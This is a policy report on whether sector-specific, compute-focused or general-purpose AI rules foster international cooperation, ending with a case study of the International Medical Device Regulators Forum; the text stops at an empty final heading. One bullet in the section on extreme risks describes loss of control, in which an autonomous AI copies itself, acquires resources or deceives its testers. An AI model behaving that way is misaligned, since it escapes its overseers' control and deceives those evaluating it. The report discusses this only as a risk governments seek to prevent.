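# How the Scope of National AI Policy Affects International Cooperation

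## Three scopes of AI policy and what counts as cooperation

AI policy is the body of laws, spending programmes and official guidance through which governments influence how people build and use artificial intelligence. National policies differ in strictness and in scope, meaning what they apply to. A government can write rules for AI in one field, such as medicine or finance, act on the computing power behind AI, or write rules for AI in general. Governments also negotiate about AI, because companies sell AI products across borders and often train them on imported chips. Does the scope a government chooses at home change how readily it cooperates abroad, and in particular, do rules for single sectors invite more cooperation than rules about computing power or AI as a whole?

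### The three scopes

Sector-specific policy sets rules for AI within one field and usually leaves them to the authority that already supervises that field. The United Kingdom mostly takes this approach, relying on its existing sectoral regulators, as Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) note in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, a comparison of eight jurisdictions. Different regulators therefore oversee a hospital's diagnostic software and a bank's lending model, and each has its own practices and counterparts abroad.

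Compute-focused policy targets the chips and data centres that AI developers need, or applies once a model's training exceeds a set amount of computing. "Compute" means both the chips and the work they do. The best-known example is the United States' export controls on advanced chips and the equipment used to make them.

General-purpose policy covers AI whatever people use it for. An example is South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters. CSET's translation of the law, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), defines AI as the electronic implementation of human intellectual abilities such as learning, reasoning and judgment, without mentioning any field of use.

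Lawyers often speak of "horizontal" and "vertical" regulation instead. *Lessons From the World's Two Experiments in AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2023) defines a horizontal approach as one comprehensive regulation for the many effects of AI, and a vertical approach as separate regulations for different applications or types of AI. "Vertical" is a little wider than "sector-specific", because a rule about one type of AI, such as algorithms that recommend content, applies to shops, newspapers and video sites. China's algorithm regulations, which the Carnegie Endowment places towards the vertical end, therefore fall between a sector rule and a general one.

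### Two meanings of "general-purpose"

The phrase "general-purpose AI policy" can mean either a horizontal law, which is a single law for AI across all fields of activity, or a set of rules for general-purpose AI models. These are the large models behind chatbots and similar products. They can do many different tasks, and other companies build them into their own products.

These scopes cover different people. A horizontal law covers a program that only reads chest X-rays, because it is AI, but rules for general-purpose models don't, because it has only one task. Those rules apply mainly to the developers of large models, and their strictest parts may apply to very few firms, since the European Commission counts only "a handful of companies" among the makers of the most advanced models. Diplomacy therefore has very different starting points, because a horizontal law can involve hospitals,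 employers and toy makers throughout an economy, while a rule for frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) may concern a few companies in one or two countries.

Countries also disagree about what a general-purpose model is, or don't define it. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) collected 52 definitions across twenty jurisdictions, excluding the two AI superpowers. All but South Africa, Peru and Switzerland had at least one. Half of the definitions describe a model, and only four describe a system in the EU-law sense of a finished product built on a model. The most common element, training on vast unlabelled data, appears in just 22. Fifteen of the binding instruments in the collection, or three quarters, impose obligations without a definition, and the precise definitions are mostly in documents with little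 legal consequence. Two governments that both announce rules for "general-purpose AI" may therefore mean different things, and negotiators would have to resolve that difference first.

### One law, several scopes

Few policies keep to a single scope. The EU AI Act, the European Union's main AI law, describes itself as horizontal, but many of its duties depend on older laws for particular products. The *Annex I* page of artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website that reproduces the Act, lists toys, lifts and medical devices, for which the Act applies alongside the product law. It also lists cars, railways and aviation, for which only a few of the Act's articles apply directly. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved machinery from the first group to the second and described the change as a move to "a sectoral approach".

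The same Act has a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations by a computer). Under Article 51 in the European Commission's consolidated text, a general-purpose model that took more than 10^25 FLOP to train is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which puts it in a more strictly regulated class. The Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act* also uses computation to help decide which models count as general-purpose, with a working test of more than 10^23 FLOP plus the ability to generate language.

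South Korea's law has a similar mixture. Its heaviest everyday duties apply to "high-impact AI", which in CSET's translation is largely a list of sectors, including energy, drinking water, medical devices, nuclear facilities, transport and school assessment. According to the International Trade Administration, a separate track for very large systems uses a threshold of 10^26 FLOP together with other criteria.

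It is therefore better to classify and compare individual provisions by scope than whole statutes or countries. If European and Korean officials reached an agreement on AI in medical devices, for example, it would be evidence about sector-specific rules, even though both work under horizontal laws.

### Why many-use models strain sector rules

Sector regulation of AI developed around systems built for a single task, such as a credit-scoring model that predicts who will repay a loan. The developer of such a model knows its purpose from the start, usually works closely with the customer, and can test the model on past cases with known outcomes. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) explains that regulators could rely on these tests because they have an obvious target, the range of inputs is limited, and another examiner can repeat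 the result.

A general-purpose model has no such target. Its developer trains it on a broad objective, such as predicting the next word, and other firms then adapt it. The same model might write children's stories, draft contracts, write code and screen job applicants. Each use raises its own concerns, such as unsuitable material in the stories or leaked client secrets in the contracts, and some law already covers each use. But no sector regulator is obviously responsible for the model itself. A medical regulator can examine a diagnostic product built on the model, but the company that trained it may be in another country, may never have considered diagnosis, and may supply the model for many other products. Once a hospital's supplier has fine-tuned the model, meaning trained it further for a particular purpose, it is also hard to tell which company caused a fault.

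Wang and colleagues would rather have governments regulate applications and consequences than the model itself, and keep technical measures for severe risks that use-based rules cannot practically handle. They think the model is a poor target because the features that all its uses share are mostly technical, such as size and training compute, and a regulator can learn little from these about harm in any particular use. Rules based on such features are broad and shallow.

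Supporters of upstream rules argue that use-based rules leave gaps. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) points out that one copy of a model needs little computing power to run, so nobody can find every place where someone is using it. Thieves or foreign states may take a copy and ignore the rules. Some dangers, such as help with designing a pathogen, can arise even when the model isn't used in a sensitive sector. Both sides accept upstream rules for extreme risks and expect rules on use to continue, but they disagree about how much weight the upstream rules should carry.

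### What makes compute governable

A regulator who wants to govern AI through its inputs can try to control data, algorithms, skilled people or compute. Sastry and colleagues compare these inputs and argue for targeting compute, citing four of its properties.

- **Detectability.** In early 2024 the largest AI supercomputers had tens of thousands of specialised chips and drew dozens of megawatts. Buildings on that scale need permits, cooling and power lines, and most of them show up in satellite images.
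- **Excludability.** Whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. Data and algorithms behave differently: once someone has published them, anyone can copy them at almost no cost. The US government learned this in the 1970s, when it tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption method.
- **Quantifiability.** Officials can count chips and measure their speed. They have no comparable way to count talent.
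- **Concentrated supply.** One Taiwanese company, TSMC, made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips when the study appeared. It depended on lithography machines from a single Dutch firm, ASML, and the American company NVIDIA had over 90 per cent of the market for designing data-centre graphics chips. These shares can change.

In their ratings, compute scores "high" on all four properties, and none of the other three inputs scores "high" on any. Compute has also mattered a great deal to results. The most capable general models have tended to be those trained with the most compute, and the amount used to train notable systems grew about 350-million-fold in thirteen years.

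This approach has gaps. A satellite image of a data centre does not show what its computers are doing, and most large centres also run non-AI work. A state with enough motive could build data centres underground. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that the main policy instruments assume hardware controls are technically feasible without demonstrating it. Better algorithms also let developers get the same ability from less computation, so a fixed threshold gradually stops matching the level of danger it was meant to mark.

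The term "compute-focused" covers two different practices, which Sastry and colleagues distinguish in a footnote. Export controls restrict who can get chips. Compute thresholds use the size of a training run to sort models into legal classes, and the duties that follow, such as testing and reporting, may have nothing to do with chips. Thresholds therefore belong partly to compute-focused policy and partly to the rules for general-purpose models. Export controls can also work against an unwilling country, while a shared threshold needs that country's consent. Findings from the cases about one practice may not apply to the other.

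### A scale for cooperation

Cooperation can mean anything from an annual meeting to a treaty with inspectors, so the cases need a common measure. The scale below is original to this report, not taken from a treaty or published index. It measures depth, or how much an agreement changes what states would otherwise have done.

| Grade | Form | What states take on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Regular talks | They meet on a schedule and exchange views |
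| 2 | Common principles | They endorse the same aims in a shared text |
| 3 | Common technical standards or test methods | They measure or build things in the same way |
| 4 | Mutual recognition | They accept one another's approvals of a product |
| 5 | Binding duties with verification | They accept legal obligations and let others check on them |

Mutual recognition ranks above common standards because it requires more trust from a government. Two countries may test a medical scanner by the same method but each still insist on doing its own testing. Under mutual recognition, one country admits the scanner because the other has approved it, and so trusts a foreign office with the safety of its own patients. The fifth grade of cooperation includes verification, which is how states check that others are keeping an agreement. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which restricts the production and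 stockpiling of certain chemicals and provides for inspections, is a model from outside AI.

Most of what governments have agreed about AI so far is soft law, meaning guidance, codes and declarations that create no legal duty. Prabhakar and colleagues observe that voluntary guidance sometimes explains a practice in more detail than binding legislation does. However, organisations face no penalty for ignoring it. Soft law will usually fall in the second or third grade of the scale.

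A treaty that binds its members but gives nobody the means to check on them falls short of the fifth grade. It takes the grade that matches what it actually has states do, with a note that it is binding. If one country copies another's law without an agreement between them, that is convergence, and it gets no grade. The scale also records the form of an agreement more reliably than its effect. A binding promise to carry on as before is still shallow, and evidence of this should count against the grade.

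This report records participation separately from the grade, noting how many states joined and whether both the United States and China did. A combined score would hide the trade-off between depth and participation, making a deep agreement among five allies look like a shallow one among 190 states. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, expect the deepest cooperation among like-minded allies and only "narrower common ground" in wider groups. They describe cooperation between the United States and China as tentative, even though each country backed the other's AI resolution at the UN General Assembly.

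### Scope and its rivals

This report tests the claim that sector-specific measures lead to deeper or wider cooperation than compute-focused or general-purpose ones. Even if the grades support that claim, the cause may be something other than scope, most obviously military value. AI is a dual-use technology, meaning it can serve both peaceful and destructive ends. Kerry and colleagues give the example of protein-folding models, which help to find new drugs and could also help to make biological weapons. Advanced chips and frontier models matter much more to armed forces than software that reads mammograms. If countries cooperated on mammogram software but clashed over chips, that would fit the claim about scope, but it would fit equally well with states sharing technology they don't expect to use in war.

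Autonomous weapons help separate the effect of narrow scope from that of military value, because rules for them are as sector-specific as rules for medical devices, but the weapons have very high military value. If narrow scope determines how much countries cooperate, weapons talks should receive grades close to those for medical devices. If military value does, their grades should be much lower. Compute cannot separate the two effects, because it is hard to think of a serious measure on advanced chips in which no army has a stake.

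The prospect of international agreement may also influence the scope of a national policy. Officials who already expect to agree with their foreign counterparts have good reason to pick a narrow subject and write a sector measure. Seven cases are too few to rule this out statistically, but it is less plausible where a country had its sector rules in place years before anyone proposed an international agreement.

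## The arguments over which scope helps cooperation

Almost everyone who writes about international AI cooperation recommends starting with something narrow, but they disagree about what. Some would start with fields such as farming and medicine, some with a short list of catastrophes that no government wants, and some with rules on how people use AI that leave the underlying research unregulated. Only success in particular fields would directly support the claim that sector-specific policy helps cooperation. An older argument about treaties also gives reason to distrust easy success of any kind.

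### Starting with particular fields

Turobov, Coyle and Harding (2024), in *Moving beyond competition*, make a detailed case for sectors. They work on the AI & Geopolitics Project at the University of Cambridge, and they want governments to begin with agriculture, education, cybersecurity, the environment and healthcare. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. International organisations already work in these fields, so governments don't need to build a new institution first.
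2. The fields raise few security concerns, so states can cooperate there and still protect what they need against rivals.
3. Early successes build trust and working relationships, which states can then use on harder subjects.

If all three premises hold, governments can make progress without first agreeing on broad principles for AI.

The evidence is 714 policy documents from 2016 to March 2024: 63 from the United Nations, 145 from NATO, 143 from the World Trade Organization (WTO) and 363 from the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. A customised version of ChatGPT did the first round of coding, attaching short labels to passages. *Using ChatGPT for Thematic Analysis* (2024), an earlier paper by the same team, describes this method and reports over 700 labels from the 63 UN documents. The researchers then developed the themes themselves and drew a network linking each organisation to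 the themes in its documents. They treat a theme that several organisations share as a natural place to cooperate.

The network's main weakness is that a theme in an organisation's documents shows only that people there thought the subject worth discussing, not that any two governments agreed to do anything about it. Part of the evidence for the environment, for instance, is an OECD statement that AI improved fuel efficiency at trucking companies by 15 per cent, which concerns trucking rather than cooperation between governments. The evidence for agriculture includes WTO documents on mobile equipment that puts cotton farmers in different countries in touch. That is closer to cooperation, but it has nothing to do with rules for AI. The use of ChatGPT is a smaller problem, since the model had to supply a quotation for each label and readers can look these up.

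Another problem is that China belongs to neither NATO nor the OECD, which supplied 508 of the 714 documents, or 71 per cent. Much of the overlap is therefore among American allies and partners, who could be expected to cooperate anyway. Cybersecurity is also an odd choice for a list of fields with few security concerns. Turobov and colleagues cite NATO's decision that a cyberattack can trigger Article 5, its collective defence clause, but this deep cooperation is directed against adversaries.

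The study also does not compare sectors with the alternatives. One of the three clusters in its network consists of general principles, where NATO's rules for responsible AI, the OECD's work on trustworthy AI and the UN's human rights approach overlap. Broad principles are therefore also a point of convergence by the study's own measure.

### A second look, from outside the West

*Pragmatic pluralism* (2025), by the same researchers, examined a wider sample of 327 documents from the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), the African Union and the G20. This partly solves the membership problem, because the United States and China both belong to APEC and the G20.

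Of the five fields in the earlier study, only education and the environment were linked to all four forums in the new sample. The researchers linked a theme to a forum if the forum's documents mentioned it at least eight times. Cybersecurity reached that threshold in three forums, and agriculture and healthcare in two at most. Ten themes, including education and the environment, reached it in all four, and most of the ten are broad, such as digital transformation and gender equality. Turobov and colleagues expect little geopolitical friction over climate, at least until some countries decide it is a hoax.

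Their advice also changed. They now want governments to move from making AI rules for each domain to using AI together on shared problems, such as pandemics or floods. This may well be good advice, but it has less to do with regulatory scope. Two countries that want to predict floods together need weather data, money and engineers, and they could run the project whether their AI laws were sectoral or horizontal.

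Turobov and colleagues observe that the G20 adopts high-level principles because it includes rivals who can't easily agree on detailed operational rules. This counts against the view of sector-first advocates, who expect rivals to agree more easily on practical detail than on principle. The G20 rivals presumably found principles easier to agree on because principles committed them to less.

The researchers do offer a way for countries with different laws to work together, which they call functional equivalence. A government asks whether a partner's law achieves the same result as its own, even if the two laws differ. One country might prevent biased lending software by testing it in a supervised trial, and another by auditing it after release. If each accepted the other's method as good enough, they would be close to mutual recognition. Functional equivalence is easier to apply within a single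 sector, though it isn't limited to sectoral laws. Officials can compare two ways of checking a lending model, but it is hard to say what "the same result" would mean for two whole AI laws.

Critics object that regional frameworks of this kind have no enforcement. Turobov and colleagues reply that enforcement comes through training and peer pressure, since no country can carry out complex safety checks without qualified staff. This is a fair answer for governments that want to comply but can't, though it doesn't address those that could comply but don't want to.

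### Whether cooperation spreads

The hope that small successes lead to larger ones is much older than AI. In 1943 David Mitrany's *A Working Peace System* proposed that states build peace through international agencies that each perform one practical task, an approach that became known as functionalism. In the 1950s the American political scientist Ernst Haas described a more specific mechanism, which he called "spillover", after studying the European Coal and Steel Community, in which six countries pooled control of the two industries. The common market in coal worked badly while each country's railways charged more to carry foreign coal, so governments had a reason to cooperate on transport too. Companies and trade unions also began to lobby the new institution and to want more from it.

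Haas expected an unsolved problem in one field to force governments to cooperate in the next, whether or not they trusted each other. Turobov and colleagues make a weaker argument that depends on trust. They expect officials who have worked together on an easy subject to trust one another on a harder one, but they give no example of this happening with AI.

This second kind of spillover is plausible in AI. A medical regulator assessing a product built on a general-purpose model may need information that only the model's developer has, and the developer may be abroad. After enough such cases, health officials might press for common rules on the models themselves. Problems in medicine or farming seem much less likely to force governments to cooperate on chip exports. Sector agreements could therefore spill over into general-purpose policy without easing disputes about compute.

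Functionalism also has well-known weaknesses. *Que reste-t-il du fonctionnalisme international?*, an essay on Mitrany's legacy, faults the theory for implying that debate among experts can resolve political conflicts. *International functionalism and democracy* discusses the related complaint that Mitrany expected nobody to contest the decisions of international technocrats, but treats this expectation as inessential to the underlying theory. The complaint still applies to AI. If a diagnostic program misses more cancers in one ethnic group than in another, experts can measure the gap, but their technical knowledge can't settle whether a health service should buy the program anyway.

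Wider disputes can also affect agreements limited to one field. *Pragmatic pluralism* reports that African Union and ASEAN documents treat data as a national resource that needs protection, while APEC and the G20 favour letting it flow across borders. Turobov and colleagues think nobody can merge these positions into one framework, and suggest limited "data bridges" for purposes such as climate research. An agreement on medical AI would face the same dispute if it covered patient records.

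Europe's record on spillover is mixed. The coal and steel community led to a wider common market. But in 1965 France stopped attending the Council of Ministers for about seven months in a quarrel over farm finance and national vetoes. Haas himself later called the theory of regional integration obsolescent. Because spillover stalled even among six neighbours and allies, it is a weak basis for predicting what the United States and China will do.

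### Starting with the worst dangers

The Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank in Mumbai, would instead start with the highest-stakes risks. *The Essential Convergence* (2026) proposes a Global Compact on Extreme AI Risks, which would set minimum safeguards against the worst dangers and leave the rest of each country's AI law alone.

ICT4Peace's *New Report Finds Emerging AI Safety Convergence* (2026), a press note from a foundation that co-hosted the launch, lists four categories of risk that governments increasingly recognise:

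- **Cyberattacks.** AI could find software flaws and carry out attacks in several stages without human help. AI in nuclear warning systems could also leave leaders less time to decide, and so make a catastrophic mistake more likely.
- **Biological and chemical weapons.** ICT4Peace reports evidence that non-experts using advanced models can write laboratory protocols of nearly expert quality.
- **Mass manipulation.** Generated text, images and video could support influence campaigns larger and more sophisticated than earlier propaganda.
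- **Loss of control.** A highly autonomous system might copy itself, acquire resources or deceive the people testing it, and people might be unable to regain control.

The argument relies on self-interest, not trust. Because these dangers cross borders, a failure in one country can hurt all the others, so each government gains if its rivals are careful. The Strategic Foresight Group adds that governments are already moving in the same direction, which should make agreement easier.

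GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), a commentary that the Geneva Centre for Security Policy reposted from *Forbes*, sets out the evidence. Chinese standards and a framework by the Shanghai AI Lab and the consultancy Concordia call for testing before release. The EU AI Act places duties on the makers of the most capable models. In June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to design a voluntary scheme that would give the government up to 30 days with a model before release. Several of the rules require or encourage companies to report serious incidents. A rough reference point for training compute is also emerging, at around 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP.

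Most of these similarities reflect convergence rather than cooperation. The Shanghai framework and one from G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, are not government policy. The American scheme is voluntary and rules out mandatory licensing, whereas the European duties are law. The clearest sign of cooperation is a May 2026 statement by US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Washington and Beijing would establish a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists and other rogue actors.

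The list of dangers is also less settled than its supporters suggest. The commentary puts all four under a heading about risks "nobody disputes" but calls the fourth, loss of control, the most debated. According to ICT4Peace, the Compact's safeguards aim at two ultimate dangers, weapons of mass destruction and irreversible loss of control, so manipulation is no longer a target in its own right.

Cooperation against a harm probably depends more on who would cause it than on how bad it would be. No government wants a terrorist group to design a pathogen, so states give up little that they value by preventing it. But states carry out cyberattacks themselves, and GCSP notes that government analysts have already documented hostile states using frontier models to automate attacks. A pact against cyber misuse by criminals may be possible, but one that restrained the signatories' own intelligence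 services would be much harder to agree on. The protocol that Bessent described fits this pattern because it is about terrorists and rogue actors.

The Compact would be narrow without being sectoral. It covers a few dangers, but its instruments, tests and thresholds for frontier models, are general-purpose and partly compute-focused. If rivals signed it, that would suggest that a narrow aim helps cooperation and doesn't require a sector rule.

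The Strategic Foresight Group also sees rules for developers as limited because they depend on the few states where the developers are based. It therefore proposes "demand-side governance", in which importing countries use certification, procurement or insurance to set safety conditions for AI sold in their markets. A country with no frontier developer could take part, but it could also act alone and would need partners mainly to gain bargaining power.

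### Regulating use and leaving development alone

Steven Koonin, a physicist and former US energy official now at the Hoover Institution, doubts that governments can restrain the development of frontier AI at all. *Regulating AI Development* (Koonin, 2026) distinguishes two meanings of "regulate AI". One is regulating its use in areas such as hiring, lending or medical diagnosis, which governments already do within their borders. The other is regulating its development, meaning the research and large training runs that produce more capable models. Koonin thinks international limits on development face three obstacles.

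The first argument concerns verification. Nuclear inspectors can visit enrichment plants and count material, but Koonin argues that a training run looks like any other large computing job from outside and that anyone can copy the finished model in seconds. Sastry and colleagues think the largest computing sites are much easier to detect than Koonin suggests (see the previous section).

The second argument is about self-interest. Koonin says countries keep agreements while compliance requires little sacrifice and defect when it requires more. Climate treaties are the main example: the costs of cutting emissions fall on identifiable industries now, while the benefits are spread over everyone later. The incentive to defect would be stronger with AI, because a country that held back might also fall behind militarily. Democracies would comply in public view, but nobody could be sure that closed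 states were complying.

The third obstacle is AI's benefits. A state that gives up nuclear weapons gives up a means of mass destruction, whereas one that limits AI development may give up better cancer diagnosis, faster drug discovery and higher crop yields. Doctors and farmers would join software companies in opposing the limits, and Koonin doubts that any government could resist that opposition for long.

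Koonin's argument is stronger as a case against development treaties than as a case for cooperation on use. The claim about use concerns what a government can do in its own territory, such as regulating hiring software, and a government that can solve a problem alone has less reason to seek partners. Sector rules might be the most practical kind of AI policy and still produce little international cooperation, unless something else, such as trade in medical devices, gave countries a reason to align them.

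Climate is only one possible example. The organisers of the Geneva launch looked instead to the protection of the ozone layer and the ban on landmines. The ozone treaty sharply reduced the chemicals it targeted, but this is consistent with Koonin's rule about cheap compliance, because industry developed substitutes that made compliance cheaper. The case does show that the cost of compliance can fall.

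Koonin supports some international agreements, provided they are narrow and verifiable. They would cover weapons that kill with no real human control, and the use of AI to design biological or chemical agents or to attack nuclear command systems. Koonin's model is the screening of DNA orders, in which companies that make DNA compare requests with a database of dangerous sequences. But where screening works, it works because someone must physically make the DNA. There is no such checkpoint for a drone's targeting software or a tool for attacking command systems, so Koonin's own first two obstacles, verification and self-interest, apply to much of this list.

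Others at the same institution draw different conclusions from the same dangers. Koonin notes that the historian Niall Ferguson wants a rapid détente between the United States and China built on AI arms control. The disagreement is over whether fear of disaster can outweigh the temptation to cheat, and there is evidence from the nuclear age for both views.

### Why the nuclear model may mislead

Proposals to limit AI development often borrow from nuclear non-proliferation, the system of treaties, export restrictions and inspections that slows the spread of nuclear weapons. Leaders at OpenAI and Google DeepMind have pointed to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, as an example for AI. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) gives three reasons against the comparison.

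AI has far more uses than nuclear technology. Nuclear power supplies under a tenth of the world's energy, and weapons dominate the technology's politics, but most uses of AI are likely to be commercial or, in armed forces, tasks such as decision support. AI also lacks an input as easy to withhold as enriched uranium. Chips come closest, but smugglers have moved advanced ones into China, and competitors can learn to make their own. Finally, the value of AI rises by degrees, whereas a country either has a nuclear weapon or doesn't, and even an old one transforms its position.

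That last difference matters for treaties because a ban on acquiring nuclear weapons has an obvious threshold, whereas negotiators would have to set a limit on AI somewhere along a continuous scale. Each state would want the limit just above its own level.

AI Frontiers recommends working through existing bodies, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization and the US Food and Drug Administration. This supports sector-specific policy only indirectly, because even if a nuclear-style agency would fail, aviation or medical bodies might not succeed with AI. The criticism of a nuclear-style agency also applies best to attempts to stop AI from spreading. It is weaker against a modest agreement to test frontier models and report accidents, which wouldn't require a monopoly on chips.

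### Easy agreements may be shallow ones

All these proposals focus on areas where agreement is comparatively easy. In the 1990s many scholars were encouraged to find that states generally complied with their treaties, even with little enforcement. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted most of the facts but disagreed with this optimistic conclusion. States choose which treaties to sign, and they often choose ones that require little more than they would have done anyway, so high compliance may show only that the treaties were shallow.

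Deeper agreements make cheating more tempting. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two countries agree to accept each other's tests of medical software, and each gains 5 a year. One could gain an extra 2 by finding pretexts to keep foreign products out, but the other would notice and suspend the deal for a year. The cheater would gain 2 and lose 5, so it has no reason to cheat. If a deeper agreement is worth 10 a year to each country and cheating brings in 20, a one-year suspension is no longer enough. The suspension has to last more than two years, and the victim has to detect the cheating. Deeper agreements therefore tend to need stronger enforcement, and good compliance with shallow agreements doesn't prove that states can do without it in deeper ones.

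The choice of fields is a problem for the sector-first argument. Turobov and colleagues favour their five fields partly because these raise few security concerns, so success there would be unsurprising and would be little evidence of whether a sectoral approach could work for weapons. Even within medicine, a joint statement of principles by two agencies changes almost nothing if they already test diagnostic software in much the same way.

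The Strategic Foresight Group's plan is open to the same objection. According to ICT4Peace, the plan shifts the debate from what governments should do to what they are already doing. That makes a compact easier to sign, but one that only recorded existing practice would be shallow. Making the voluntary American tests compulsory or letting foreign experts check the results, for example, would deepen it.

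Wide participation also pushes agreements toward weaker terms, because a text that every country will sign has to suit the least willing. Downs and colleagues give the example of the Mediterranean Action Plan, a regional programme against marine pollution, in which states reached agreement by giving up meaningful restrictions. Governments can partly avoid this trade-off by starting with a few willing states and admitting others later on the same terms. Depth also has several components, including strict duties, inspections and help for poorer members, and not all of them necessarily discourage states from joining, since technical help may attract them.

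Supporters of sector agreements have one good reply to the depth objection, which is that some cooperation changes what states do without tempting them to cheat. If two countries adopt the same format for reporting faults in medical software, each benefits from matching the other, and a government that abandoned the format would mostly inconvenience its own companies. Such an agreement can hold without inspectors or penalties. Many technical standards work this way, and sector regulators write a lot of them. But this advantage comes from the type of problem, not the narrowness of the field. A ban on autonomous weapons is just as narrow, yet an army that secretly kept its weapons while its rival destroyed them would gain a great deal.

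## Medical devices that use AI

Medical device regulators already share codes for reporting faults. They agreed on these codes in the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of authorities that oversee products such as pacemakers, scanners and diagnostic software. The forum replaced an older task force in 2011 and now also writes documents about AI.

### How the forum reaches agreement

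A management committee of twelve authorities makes the forum's decisions. The forum's terms of reference (IMDRF, 2024) list eleven of them: Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, the European Union, Japan, Russia, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Switzerland joined in March 2025, according to the trade association MedTech Europe (2025). All twelve were still listed as members in September 2026, so the United States, the EU, Japan, China and Russia all have an equal say. Total membership, including observers and affiliates with no part in decisions, grew from 17 to 47 in four years, according to *IMDRF emphasizes engagement, governance reform*, a report from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff.

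The World Health Organization (WHO) is an official observer in the forum, where it attends the closed meetings but has no say in decisions. The United States left the WHO in January 2026, but American officials still work alongside it in the forum.

In its operating procedures, IMDRF (2025) describes seven stages for a technical document. A member or the industry group proposes a topic, and if the committee approves, a working group writes a draft. The committee then clears the draft for public comment, which usually lasts up to three months. The working group revises it, the committee endorses the final text, and the forum publishes it. The process should take 18 to 24 months. The committee works by consensus, and in exceptional cases a member can decline to carry out a decision.

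Implementation is the last stage, and each regulator decides whether to implement the document. It has no legal force until a national authority writes it into guidance or law. Members can lose their seats for neglecting their share of the forum's work, but not for declining to adopt its technical documents.

### From three regulators to twelve

In October 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), Health Canada and Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) issued ten principles for developing medical devices that use machine learning, the kind of AI that learns patterns from data. MHRA's *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* names the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) among the bodies that could develop the principles further.

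Suppose a company trains a program to find cancer in mammograms. Under the principles, the company should test the program on different mammograms from those used in training, and check for hidden links between the two sets, such as images from the same patients. The images should represent the women who will have the scans, including their ages and ethnic backgrounds. Testers should measure how well the program does alone and how well a radiologist does with its help. After the product goes on sale, the company should keep checking its performance. The principles set no numerical thresholds, such as a minimum number of patients or a maximum number of missed cancers.

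In January 2025 the forum published its own version, IMDRF's *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2025). *IMDRF finalizes good machine learning practice, software risk documents* (Al-Faruque and Mezher, 2025) described its ten principles as "practically identical" to those of 2021. FDA's web page *Good Machine Learning Practice for Medical Device Development* now refers readers to the forum's text. Bringing in more countries usually weakens an agreement, as Downs and colleagues argued, but this one hardly changed, probably because no country had to adopt it.

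Seven of the twelve members told IMDRF (2025) in its yearly survey that they had implemented the principles by September 2025. A year later, IMDRF (2026) counted nine, with China and Singapore added. Australia had partly implemented them, and Brazil and Russia had not. "Implemented" means a regulator follows all the relevant elements, but regulators grade themselves, and the survey doesn't record what they changed. Three of the first seven had written the principles, so they may have had nothing to change.

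The survey also covers other documents, some of which require more of a regulator than agreeing with ten principles. The table shows what four members reported in September 2026.

| IMDRF document | United States | EU | Japan | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten machine learning principles | Implemented | Implemented | Implemented | Implemented |
| Definitions for machine learning devices | Implemented | Implemented | Partly | Implemented |
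| Codes for reporting faults | Implemented | Implemented | Implemented | Partly |
| Data set for exchanging fault reports between regulators | Implemented | Implemented | Partly | Not implemented |
| Common table of contents for applications (devices other than laboratory tests) | Implemented | Not implemented | Not implemented | Implemented |

Members have been less consistent in adopting the documents that would change daily work. Rivalry doesn't explain all the gaps, since the United States and China both use the common application format while the EU and Japan do not. Members can also reverse course. In 2025 the United States reported that it had fully implemented the forum's framework for sorting medical software by risk, but in 2026 it reported only partial implementation.

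### Approving updates in advance

A regulator normally approves a particular version of a device. If a company retrains its mammogram program on newer images, it may have to apply again and wait, even if the new version finds more cancers. The company can avoid this with a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and how each could affect safety. If the regulator accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without another application.

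The mammogram company might, for example, plan to retrain its program once a year on images from new scanners. It could promise to release each new version only if that version finds at least 90 per cent of the cancers in a fixed test set and raises no more false alarms than the old one. The company couldn't use the plan to start selling the program for lung scans, because changes have to stay within the product's original purpose.

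These plans followed the same route as the machine learning principles. A 2022 law explicitly allowed the FDA to accept them. In October 2023 the American, Canadian and British regulators agreed on five joint principles, set out in MHRA's *Predetermined change control plans for machine learning-enabled medical devices* (2023). RAPS's *IMDRF plans new PCCP guideline, adds new affiliates* (2025) reports that the forum asked its software working group in 2024 to write a common document, and that the committee approved a draft in September 2025. IMDRF published the final version, *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), on 6 August 2026.

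*IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) summarises the IMDRF's five principles for predetermined change control plans (PCCPs). Changes should stay within the device's intended use, and regulators should consider risk and the product's whole life, ask for evidence, and insist on openness with users. The IMDRF document covers all medical device software, whereas the 2023 principles covered only machine learning. It also warns companies that countries are adopting the plans unevenly and that changing an approved plan will usually require a new approval.

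The United States and Canada chair the software working group. IMDRF's *Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Working Group Update* (2026) does not list China or Russia among the group's members, so both countries take part in the forum but not in writing the group's text.

### One product, two approvals

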